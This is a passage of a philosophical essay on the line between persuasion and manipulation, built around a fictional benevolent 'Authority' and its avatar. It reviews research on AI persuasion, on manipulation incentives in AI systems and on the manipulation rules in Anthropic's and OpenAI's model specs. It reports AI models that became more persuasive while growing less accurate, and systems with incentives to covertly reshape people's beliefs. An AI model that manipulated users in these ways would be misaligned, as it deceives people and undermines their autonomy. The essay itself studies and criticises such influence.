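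One of Armstrong's readers asked whether a teacher who wants a student to understand is manipulating the student, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding quite well. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so we rely on our values when we call it teaching. The reader replied that facts don't depend on anyone's values, and that an AI could share the facts a student would find most useful or surprising. This answers only part of Armstrong's point. Whether Old Earth has actors on it is a plain fact, but nobody can learn every fact, and to choose the useful ones we need a view about what they should be useful for.

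The same reader borrowed a better suggestion from computer security, where it is usually safer to list what a program may do than what it may not. We could try to define good explanation and permit only that. Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that anyone could define explanation free of manipulation. Another reader said Armstrong had shown only that simple definitions fail, and that a complicated one might succeed. That is logically correct, but until somebody produces that definition, a society has to use judgement in borderline cases.

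### True evidence and a worse choice

Improving someone's understanding isn't enough to make influence honest, as one of those readers showed with a small example. We can suppose that Mercen has two options, and that the numbers measure how good each would be by his own standards.

| | What Mercen believes at first | True value | What he believes after hearing only about Old Earth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
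| Move to a middle heaven | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Stay on Old Earth | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Mercen starts out too hopeful about both options but ranks them correctly, so he would stay. The avatar then tells him many true things about Old Earth and nothing about the heaven. His estimate for staying falls to 2/3, while his estimate for moving is still 1. He moves, and gets 1/2 instead of the 2/3 he would have got by staying.

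His beliefs have become much more accurate. His two estimates were at first off by a total of 11/6 (1/2 and 4/3), and now they are off by a total of 1/2. But he has gone from the right choice to the wrong one.

It doesn't take much evidence to do this. Suppose each true report about Old Earth is about as informative as everything Mercen believed beforehand, and that the reports average 2/3. After n reports, his estimate for staying is

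(2 + 2n/3) / (n + 1).

This equals exactly 1 after three reports and about 0.93 after four, so the fourth true report makes him move. If he had also heard four equally informative reports about the heaven, averaging 1/2, his estimate for moving would have dropped to 0.6 and he would have stayed.

The reader who gave the example thought that doing this on purpose should count as manipulation. A careless avatar could do the same by accident if Mercen asked only about Old Earth. In either case, she should give him comparable evidence about every option he is considering. That works well for two options, but Mercen might have hundreds of heavens to choose from, and somebody would have to decide which ones to describe.

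### Four criteria for machines

A human speaker's motives are hard to judge, and an AI system's are harder. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) gives four criteria for judging whether an AI system is manipulative: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to change people if changing them would help it do its task better. For example, a program that recommends videos may get more viewing time from people whose tastes are predictable, so it would gain by making tastes more predictable. Engineers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from the system's actions to everything they affect, and finally to the score the system optimizes. If a path runs from the system's actions through people's beliefs or tastes to a higher score, the system has an incentive to change those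 beliefs or tastes.

Intent is harder to define for a machine. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects its objective. This excludes a program that changed somebody's mind by chance. Influence is covert when people don't know how the system is influencing them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applies these ideas to the European Union's ban on purposefully manipulative techniques, treats covertness as a good but imperfect sign of manipulation. Harm helps regulators decide which cases to focus on, though a system could also manipulate people for their own benefit.

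Inspectors can use these criteria even when nobody can agree on a definition of manipulation. The criteria also suggest that a powerful system needs closer watching than a weak one. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system often has an incentive to change people if it can influence them easily, but gains little from trying if its influence is small. The Authority can influence everyone without effort, and its stated goal is for people to be happy, so any change that made Mercen easier to please would help it reach that goal.

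### Byrnes on free will

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks there is a deeper problem with defining manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that our everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will. We imagine that each person has a self inside them that causes events but is not itself caused by anything. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press back through Ahmed to Bob's will and conclude that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument. If Ahmed had pressed it for his own purposes, we would have stopped at Ahmed.

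Byrnes objects that there is no point at which to stop tracing the causes of a choice, since Ahmed's own purposes also have causes, such as his upbringing, his hormones and what he had for lunch. The better we can predict a person, the harder it becomes to say which of their choices came from them. We also tend to call an influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't, which is why a famous guide is titled *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than *How to Win Friends and Manipulate People*.

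Byrnes reviews several ways to give an AI a better concept of manipulation, and finds a problem with each. We could penalise an AI for changing people's values at all, but plain facts can change what people want. We could compare people's resulting views with what they would have concluded after unlimited reflection, but it isn't clear that such reflection has a definite result or that we would like it. We could also build an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing, but he replies that nobody can explain a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. Finally, an AI could learn from people which conversations they consider acceptable, but over the years it might shift their standards.

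John Wentworth, another AI researcher, suspects that a natural concept of non-manipulation does exist. He argues that any mind solving a large problem has to divide it into smaller ones, and the parts working on these must not take over each other's goals. If I am drying a sweater for a party, the part of my mind handling the dryer mustn't take over the part concerned with looking nice. A working mind must have some way to prevent this, which might show us how people can influence each other without overriding each other's goals. Byrnes answers that the wish to look nice simply stays in the background while I work on the sweater. He thinks the only lesson for AI is to keep people's wishes in mind in the same way.

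Even if Byrnes is right about free will, it doesn't follow that persuasion and manipulation are the same. All our beliefs have causes, but we still distinguish a belief formed by looking out of the window from one formed by hypnosis. Similarly, we can ask, without assuming an uncaused self, whether Ahmed would have decided differently if the facts about the button had been different. He would have if Bob had told him the truth, but not after Bob's lie.

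His argument has more force against a speaker who can predict every reply. An ordinary friend chooses her words without knowing how Mercen will take them. The avatar says openly that she expects him to refuse if she asks to read his mind, so she doesn't ask, and she offers to mend his leg a second time because she expects him to agree. If she can foresee his response to every possible sentence, she chooses his response when she chooses her sentence. She could stay silent, but she would foresee the result of that too. Good intentions are a weak safeguard for such a speaker, and it helps if other people can talk to Mercen without her choosing what they say.

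### Rules for today's AI systems

Companies that build AI models have to set rules on manipulation while philosophers still disagree about it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, defines manipulation as influencing beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may use evidence, demonstrations and arguments, and may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use bribes or exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements.

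One of its examples shows how small the difference can be. An owner whose pet died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't say they couldn't have, but it may say that things look clearer in hindsight and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared. This is selective emphasis, and the rule allows it because it doesn't mislead the owner about whether treatment was possible. Armstrong could point out that "legitimate" and "relevant" bring values back into the definition, and the example seems to confirm this.

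The first version of OpenAI's rules for its models, published in 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Taken literally, this forbids honest persuasion along with manipulation, and would leave a model with little to offer someone about to take a dangerous dose of medicine. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a revision under which a model should help people make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) adds a commitment not to allow the company's models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy.

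Anthropic mostly restricts how the model may influence people, while OpenAI says more about who may direct it and for what purpose. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that a user can override only with an explicit instruction. It also promises not to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, and says it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or wasted time on the site. By default, Anthropic also bars businesses that build products on Claude from having it manipulate users against their own interests, for example by inventing a deadline.

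Both sets of rules let people ask for one-sided speech. If Mercen asked for the strongest possible case for moving to a heaven, a model could write it without believing it, because he would know the case was one-sided. The rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its own. Unlike the two companies, the Authority has no difficulty getting a model to obey, but it still has to decide what to tell the model to do.

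### Calling a heaven "high"

Mercen notices that "high" and "low" aren't neutral words. He tells the avatar that whoever chose them was either using their bias or revealing it, and she agrees. The Authority believes that most people will be happier in the high heavens, and it uses the word "high" hoping to change how people think. The five accounts lead to different verdicts on this.

| Manipulation as | Verdict on the name "high" |
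| --- | --- |
| Bypassing reason | Manipulative for people who absorb the word without thinking, but not for someone like Mercen who examines it |
| Hidden influence | Doubtful, because few people will notice but anyone can ask |
| Trickery | Not manipulative if the Authority believes the word is fair, but manipulative if it makes people surer than the evidence does |
| Pressure | Slightly manipulative if people feel ashamed to live somewhere "low" |
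| Indifference to reasons | Manipulative, because the word sounds just as good to people whom a high heaven wouldn't suit |

The Authority's best defence is that it had to call the heavens something, but it didn't have to pick names for their power to change minds. It could have used colours, or let the first residents decide. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice looks that make people likelier to choose well, similarly argue that a surgeon has to describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with a story about a man in a packed subway car who is bound to bump into people, and takes advantage of this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. He could have avoided that bump even though some bumping was inevitable.

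The avatar deserves some credit for answering Mercen honestly, since she could have told him that the words meant nothing. But she explains the choice of name only to someone who has already seen through it. A lecturer who enjoys arguing about words will ask, but Rance Su, who finds officials comforting and has just lost his life's work, probably won't. The people most influenced by the name therefore benefit least from the Authority's candour.

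Calling the heavens "high" is mild manipulation. Its influence on any one person is small, and we might forgive a travel agent for it, but the Authority is naming the places where everybody in the universe will live, and it hopes to change what they want. Anthropic gives a similar reason for caution about its own model, which talks to so many people that a slight push towards its views could affect a whole society. The Authority could replace "high" with an honest claim, such as that most people who have tried both kinds of heaven say they prefer this one, and let anyone check.

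### Tests a society could use

The most popular test, disclosure, is whether a method would still work if the speaker explained it to the hearer first. The forged letter would fail this test, and so would Jones's speeches, which would stop working if he announced that he quotes the Bible for votes. But nagging still works after disclosure, and the word "high" may too, since it can still sound attractive to people who know why the Authority chose it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) sets out to measure whether telling users about an AI's manipulative tactics weakens the effect on their beliefs. Some innocent methods also fail the test. A friend who praises Mercen's first chapter so that he will listen calmly to her criticism of the second might lose the benefit by telling him why she is doing it.

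We could instead ask whether the speaker would have used a bad argument if it had worked better. This test exposes the official with her three sound arguments. But the question is about something that didn't happen, and she may be the only person who knows the answer. Records help if they show what else she considered sending. A sincere fanatic passes the test easily, even if his claims terrify people, because he believes everything he says.

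One test for nagging and sulking is whether Mercen can refuse. He should be able to end the conversation without suffering for it, and without it starting again the next morning. This test catches most kinds of pressure but not trickery, since Othello could have walked away from Iago at any time and saw no reason to.

To guard against trickery, the society could let the hearer listen to the other side before deciding. If Mercen is about to move, someone who has left a middle heaven should be able to tell him why they left. In the example with two options, this would have kept him from the worse choice. But there is always another witness, and anyone who had to hear them all would never decide. Whoever picks the witnesses also has some influence over the result, so Mercen should pick at least one of them.

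Another useful check is whether he understands what he has agreed to. He could explain the best argument against moving, or predict an ordinary week in the heaven and compare his prediction with what residents report. If he can't, somebody has rushed him. Even if he can, he may have heard a misleading selection of facts, because people can understand everything they were told without knowing what was left out.

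Byrnes's remark about counsel suggests that speakers shouldn't apply these tests to themselves, since hardly anyone thinks their own advice is manipulation. The Authority could instead ask how it would react if a dissenter used its methods. Suppose Agnes sincerely believed that people are happier when they work, persuaded every mapmaker to label the high heavens "the idle heavens" for that reason, and admitted her reason to anyone who asked. If the Authority would object, it should change its own labels. Even if it wouldn't, the contest would be unequal, because Agnes has to win over the mapmakers one at a time, while the Authority can rename everything overnight.

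## How far non-invasive means can go

Even if the Authority gives up its slanted names and talks to Mercen with complete honesty, it may fail to change his mind. It could then invite him to live in a heaven for a month, rearrange the street outside his window, put a mild drug in his tea, or rewrite whatever part of his brain cares about who is in charge. Most people would find the invitation acceptable but recoil from the rewriting. A society might therefore decide to use only non-invasive means, which influence a person without altering the brain directly. To judge that rule, we need to know how much such means can achieve and whether direct alteration of the brain is the right place to draw the line.

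### Five kinds of means

| Means | How it acts on Mercen | What he can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence and argument | Gives him reasons | Check them, answer them or ignore them |
| Offered experience | Lets him live another life for a while | Decline, or come home early |
| Changed defaults and surroundings | Makes some choices easier or more noticeable | Choose differently, if he notices |
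| Drugs | Change his mood or motivation chemically | Refuse the dose, or wait for it to wear off |
| Direct editing of the brain | Changes his wants or memories | Refuse beforehand, but perhaps nothing afterwards |

The means at the top work only if Mercen understands something, while those at the bottom work whether or not he does. The means lower down are not necessarily more harmful. For example, coffee is a drug, but a cup of it will change him less than a year of skilful talk.

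The kinds also overlap. A month in a heaven would give Mercen evidence that no description could, but it would also get him used to the comfort, and he might not be able to tell which of these had changed his mind. He could guard against this by writing down beforehand what he expects and what would persuade him, then spending some weeks back home before he decides. The length of the stay also matters, because a weekend would be too short to show him what ordinary life there is like, and by the end of ten years he would in effect have moved there.

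The word "non-invasive" comes from medicine, where it has no agreed definition. Klein (2023), in *What does it mean to call a medical device invasive?*, examines four possible meanings. A device might be invasive because of how it enters the body, or because it works from inside, is foreign to the body, or leaves a permanent change. None of these is enough to define the word. People swallow an aspirin and a capsule containing a camera in the same way, but only the capsule seems invasive. The leads for a heart recording are foreign and can irritate the skin, yet hardly anyone calls them invasive, and the same is true of psychotherapy, which leaves lasting changes. Klein concludes that the word is partly a value judgement, like "cruel", and that people who use it are also warning of danger, intrusion or disruption.

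This makes the society's rule less clear than it looks. Doctors call a magnetic coil held against the scalp non-invasive because it doesn't break the skin, but it alters brain activity directly. An argument that Mercen remembers the next day has also altered his brain. The rule therefore depends on the word "directly", which we can take to mean "without passing through anything the person perceives or thinks about". Even then, officials will be tempted to call a technique non-invasive because they approve of it.

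### What talk achieves

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists thought it couldn't. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to an AI about something unrelated. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A drop of that size would take someone from 80 out of 100 to about 64, so they would still lean towards believing the theory. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false.

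In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* adds that a coding error had put extra rows into the public dataset. That September, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses, and the reduction in belief was still about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended it to beliefs with deep religious and ethnic roots.

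The finding looks sound, but conspiracy theories are easier to argue against because they are usually false. Mercen has the facts right. His case is closer to political questions, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 participants in which 19 AI models discussed 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These methods mattered more than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that where the methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. If the Authority kept whichever speakers changed the most minds, it might select the less truthful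 ones without anyone deciding to lie, so a society that insists on accuracy may have to persuade fewer people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament of over a thousand people, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The table gives the average shift in agreement, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

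| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In a typical conversation it made about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. Winning an argument this way is therefore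 poor evidence of being right.

Right after the conversation, 48% of the people who had opposed a policy supported it if they had talked to the AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. But these figures count someone who moved only from 45 to 55 as won over. Most of the change also didn't last. When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

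The effects of other kinds of conversation may last longer. In 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported a field experiment in Miami on "deep canvassing", in which canvassers ask voters to talk about times when others judged them for being different. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In the 2026 text experiments, people who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts. But typing to a stranger is a poor test of a doorstep conversation, and none of the persuaders was a friend of the person they were talking to.

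We also can't judge the quality of a shift by its size. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the changes people make after talking to an AI with the changes in deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens study and discuss an issue. This comparison is a sensible check on an AI that talks to millions of people, but we can't use it to judge whether Mercen has reasoned well, because people who study an issue carefully can still end up in the minority.

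### From attitudes to deep values

These experiments measured factual beliefs and attitudes towards things such as policies. None measured a change in a deep value. For example, Mercen's support for letting the Authority run hospitals might rise from 20 to 70 once he saw how many people it cured, even though he cared about accountability exactly as much as before.

The nearest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who found an effect even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and from an experiment cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI advice changed people's moral stance. But someone can change their verdict on a moral question while keeping the standard they used to reach it. For example, a juror who learns that the defendant has an alibi changes her verdict but still believes in punishing the guilty.

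To find out whether talk can change deep values, researchers would have to follow people for years. They would need to check whether people still defend their old standard when calm and still make sacrifices for it, and whether any change lasts away from the persuader. Ratings alone wouldn't be enough, because an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated, according to earlier findings that Hackenburg and colleagues note. *Talk2AI* (2026) goes slightly beyond single conversations by having participants discuss one topic, such as climate change or anxiety about mathematics, with the same AI model for four weeks.

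Deep values do change in ordinary life. People lose or find faith, or stop caring about the career they built their lives around. They often make new friends or suffer a loss at about the same time, which makes it hard to say how much anyone's arguments contributed. We can't infer from either the fading shifts in these experiments or the 48% whether a good enough speaker could get people to give up their deep values. A persuader as capable as the Authority might do far better than any current AI.

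### Nudges and a cafeteria spray

*The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (Douglas, 2022) describes a university cafeteria whose staff nudge customers by putting the healthiest food at eye level, which leads some to eat better. The Authority could similarly register everyone for a middle heaven unless they objected.

Mercen would object the day the form arrived. A default most influences people who haven't made up their minds, so it is weak against a deeply held value. It could still hurt him by swaying his undecided students. Defaults can also discourage people from thinking when the stakes are high. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* gives the example of elderly patients whose default is that doctors won't resuscitate them.

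Some nudges help people think. *Nudges in a post-truth world* discusses ways of presenting evidence so that people motivated to resist it respond as they should. For example, Mercen might read a report on child welfare more fairly if it came from Agnes than if an avatar handed it to him. This seems fine if Agnes has checked the report and Mercen can find out who wrote it.

Some food has to be at eye level, just as a surgeon has to describe an operation somehow. Douglas sets out this defence of nudges roughly as follows:

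1. A nudge influences people only in ways of a kind that would have influenced them anyway.
2. An intervention wrongs nobody if it influences people only in ways of a kind that would have influenced them anyway.
3. Therefore a nudge wrongs nobody.

He then imagines that the cafeteria sprays the air with a safe drug that gives customers a mild desire for the flavours found in vegetables. Body chemistry already affects every choice of lunch, through thirst, hormones and blood sugar, so the spray only replaces one chemical influence with another. If the argument makes the nudge acceptable, it seems to make the spray acceptable too, though most people would think the spray wrong.

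A defender of nudges could reply that the spray interferes with people's bodies and the shelves don't. Douglas answers that a right over one's body probably rests on a deeper right to run one's own life, which critics think nudges also infringe. He leaves defenders to accept the spray, give up some nudges, or find a difference he has missed.

The second premise looks like the one to reject. The nudge and the spray aren't innocent merely because something similar would have happened by chance, just as the packed subway car didn't excuse the man who bumped his rival out of the door. We have to ask who is influencing whom, for what purpose, and how easily the person being influenced can avoid it.

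### Whether the border matters

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the border around the brain has no moral importance of its own. According to his "parity principle", the means used to change a person's mind are irrelevant, and only the effects on that person matter. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he supports a related conclusion by claiming that mental states can extend outside the head. Suppose Mercen has thirty years of lecture notes and can't reconstruct his arguments without them. If an avatar rewrote the notes overnight, it could damage his thinking badly without touching his brain. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the principle that depends on minds literally extending into notebooks, and substantially modifies the other version. But rewriting Mercen's notes could be as bad as giving him some drugs, even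 if the notes aren't part of his mind.

The legal scholars Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel disagree, arguing that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so produce states that the person controls less and that reflect less of who they are. They want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination that protects people from severe interference by the state and others. *Critical Reflections on the Need for a Right to Mental Self-Determination* quotes a broader definition from Bublitz, under which people may decide for themselves what is in and on their minds. The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union already protects mental integrity, but *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that neither the Charter nor the courts have clearly defined it.

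Taken literally, the broad definition would cover almost every conversation. If I tell Mercen that his best student has left, I put something in his mind that he didn't choose. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* accepts that people change each other's minds all the time, by talking, publishing and sending children to school. It suggests that some of these influences could infringe the right, but that good reasons can justify them. Courts would then have to decide which reasons are good enough, as they do for other rights.

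Levy replies to Bublitz and Merkel that indirect influences, which pass through a person's psychology, can destroy as much control as direct interventions, and that some direct interventions do no harm. He adds that indirect influences currently threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply, so the distinction isn't even a useful rule of thumb.

The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* explains a compromise offered by Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer. They think the distinction between direct and indirect means is useful only to the extent that it matches a more important one, between passive and active means. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active because patients have to work at it over time. Deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes, is passive because it requires very little of them. Focquaert and Schermer allow passive means with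 proper safeguards, but worry that a sudden or hidden change may leave people unable to reflect on what has happened to them.

This is a better guide than whether a method enters the brain, because we can ask of any method what Mercen would have to do for it to work. But effort alone doesn't make a method acceptable. A recruit to a cult may work hard for years at exercises that someone else designed to make leaving unthinkable. The size of the change matters too. The review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* reports the view that a treatment should usually stop if it drastically changes a person's central values and traits, but that mild changes may be acceptable.

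In *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement*, Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017) found that members of the public were significantly more troubled by drugs for moral improvement than by other methods. Perhaps they have noticed something that Levy misses, or they can't help thinking of the side effects of real drugs. We can separate these explanations by imagining a drug without side effects.

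### A harmless pill

Suppose a pill would make Mercen content to live under the Authority, with no side effects. Levy's principle seems to imply that the Authority may as well use the pill if an honest conversation would have made him equally content.

But the conversation and the pill would affect Mercen differently. A conversation that convinced him would give him a reason he could check again later. If he had accepted the Authority because it treated children well, and it then began to treat them badly, he would see that his reason no longer held. The pill would keep him content whatever the Authority did. Levy can therefore condemn this pill for what it does to Mercen's judgement, without referring to his brain.

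A second pill might quiet Mercen's fear for an afternoon so that he could think clearly. This would fit a proposal quoted in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* that drugs should facilitate moral learning and not determine its result. If he takes the pill knowingly, it seems no worse than going for a walk to calm down. But if an avatar slipped it into his tea, he would be right to be furious, even if it left his judgement slightly better and wore off by evening. A right to decide what happens in his own mind explains this more easily than a principle about effects does.

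Levy's defenders could answer that taking the decision away from Mercen is itself one of the effects, and that he would have the same complaint if the avatar had secretly calmed him with specially composed music. This is a good answer, but it means that secrecy and lack of consent explain what was wrong with the tea, and a right to mental self-determination protects people against both. The two sides now agree about the tea, and neither has to say that chemistry is worse than music.

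They could still disagree about a pill that someone wants. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that drugs aimed at people's moral attitudes bypass their reasoning even when they consent, and so make them passive recipients of their improvement. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* compares a woman who spends years becoming patient and honest with another who gets the same character from a pill. The second woman may have less to be proud of, but nobody has wronged her. If Mercen grew tired of his objection and asked for the first pill, the society should make sure that he wasn't asking on one of his lonely evenings, and should offer a temporary dose before a permanent one. It would have much less reason to refuse him the pill than to forbid its agents to suggest it.

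### Total control of surroundings

The rule against touching the brain protects people least when a society controls everything else. Suppose the Authority never drugs Mercen but chooses the neighbours he meets, most of whom are 'spians, and the books in the shop. It makes his roof leak on the days when he feels most settled and arranges for a cheerful letter from a heaven to arrive the next morning. Nobody lies to him. He thinks about everything that happens and, after two years, decides he would like to leave.

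All of this is non-invasive by the society's definition, since it reaches Mercen through what he perceives, yet it is worse than the calming pill. It is clearly wrong by Levy's principle. It also violates the right Bublitz and Merkel propose, provided that the right covers severe indirect interference. Their argument about bypassing psychological capacities doesn't explain why, because Mercen used his capacities throughout, even though the Authority controlled nearly everything he had to use them on.

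The parts of the plan all push Mercen the same way, which accidents would not do. Each part alone might pass as a harmless nudge, since a roof, for example, could leak by accident. But suppose 100 small influences reach him in a month, each with a strength of 1, and each pushes him either towards a heaven or towards staying. If chance sets each direction independently, the pushes mostly cancel, and the typical net push is about √100 = 10. If the Authority points them all the same way, the net push is 100. So the argument that nudges merely replace one influence with another fails when the Authority arranges someone's whole life, though it may look plausible for the arrangement of a single shelf.

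Judging nudges one at a time is therefore a mistake when one agent controls many of them. *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* reports that Douglas and a co-author count nudges among the mental interferences people should be protected from. In a cafeteria, a notice on the wall might be enough protection. Protection from the Authority's nudges should include a public record of every change it makes to influence people, and places whose residents arrange their own streets, shops and schools. Mercen could then live among influences from many people with different aims.

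### Correcting Joyce

If the Authority used drugs or brain surgery to correct Joyce's personality without Joyce's consent, it would go far beyond persuasion. Yet many people who would forbid the Authority from drugging Mercen may be less sure about forbidding such treatment for someone who has hurt others.

Most people think that a state may imprison serious offenders without their consent. In *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*, Douglas (2014) asks why it may not also inject some of them with a drug that makes them less aggressive. The obvious reply is that people have a right to bodily integrity. But people also have rights to move freely and to choose their company, and committing a serious crime seems to weaken those rights enough to permit prison. Someone who accepts this has to explain why the crime doesn't also weaken the right to bodily integrity. Douglas argues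 that requiring consent for such treatment is harder to defend than people assume, but he doesn't claim to have refuted the requirement.

Barn (2016) points out in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as 'Criminal Rehabilitation'?* that this argument depends on the claims that imprisonment without consent is justified and that it doesn't differ meaningfully from forced medical treatment. *Punishing Intentions and Neurointerventions* denies the second claim, because compulsory treatment interferes with an offender's mental states in an objectionable way that prison doesn't. Prison also changes people's minds, often for the worse, but a prisoner can still think the sentence was unjust, whereas a drug that removed that thought would take away the prisoner's ability to object to the drug.

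In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, Douglas (2024) later defended a right that could help explain this difference. He describes several interventions that seem wrong, argues that five other explanations don't fully explain why they are wrong, and concludes that people have a right against interference with their minds. The argument is only as strong as our reactions to the cases. Even if it succeeds, a serious crime might weaken this right too, so Douglas's earlier challenge remains.

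States imprison people partly because they can't watch every offender all the time. A post-scarcity society could do this more easily, so the Authority could send an avatar to accompany Joyce everywhere and stop any attempt to hurt someone. This would be a heavy burden, but it would protect other people without imprisoning or drugging Joyce. The Authority could still offer treatment, and Joyce might accept it to get rid of the avatar. That would put some pressure on Joyce, so someone other than the Authority should check that the supervision is no stricter than safety requires.

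None of this applies to Mercen. Douglas's argument depends on offenders losing some protection because of what they have done, and Mercen has only disagreed. If the society treated disagreement itself as a danger, it could use the same argument against every dissenter.

### When to stop

Honest persuasion leaves the hearer able to refuse, so an honest persuader has to be prepared to fail. Suppose the Authority argues with Mercen for a year, then offers him a trial, then rearranges his street, and finally drugs his tea, each time because the previous method didn't work. Even if the first year's arguments were excellent, his answer to them made no difference to the outcome, because the Authority would accept only one answer.

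If the Authority can't accept failure and blames every refusal on some fault in Mercen, it will never learn when its own argument is bad.

Persuasion can turn into pressure even if every conversation is fair. Suppose that on any given day there is a 1% chance that Mercen is tired or lonely enough to agree to move, and that once he agrees he can't come back. If an avatar asks him every day, the chance that he is still at home after n days is

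0.99ⁿ.

After a year of daily requests, there is only about a 2.6% chance that he is still at home, although he was 99% likely to refuse on any one day. If the avatar asks only once a year, he has about a 90% chance of still being at home after ten years. The calculation assumes that his answers are independent. In reality, constant asking might make him more stubborn or wear him down faster.

The unfairness arises because his "no" lasts a day and his "yes" is permanent. The society could correct this by letting him return easily, or by acting on his agreement only after he had given it on three separate occasions. If he had a 1% chance of agreeing in a lapse each time, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, whereas a man who had really changed his mind could easily repeat his agreement. The occasions should be months apart, because most of the attitude change in the experiments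 had faded by the time the researchers asked again.

Fading also gives a persuader a reason to keep coming back. The Authority might have to talk to Mercen every few weeks to keep him convinced, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Needing reinforcement doesn't make a conviction false or shallow. Churches and political parties meet regularly partly to keep their members' convictions alive. But their members choose to attend, and Mercen should also be free to choose whether to talk to the avatar.

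The avatar can tell Mercen how to find her and then leave him alone, returning only if he asks, if his situation changes, or if she has important new evidence, which doesn't include a better phrasing of last year's argument. This may seem cold, since a good friend doesn't give up on an alcoholic after one refusal, and a doctor may ask a patient more than once about an operation that would save her life. But those people are in serious danger and may soon lose the chance to change their minds. Mercen is in no such danger, and the heavens will still be there next year. If a flood were about to reach his house, the avatar should warn him even if he had told her never to come back, because she wouldn't be trying to win the argument.

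The duty to stop has to bind the Authority as a whole. Otherwise it could send forty avatars and have each one leave after a single refusal. Mercen's former students are free to visit and tell him he is wrong, as friends do, but only if the Authority hasn't sent them.

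## Whether later approval justifies changing someone

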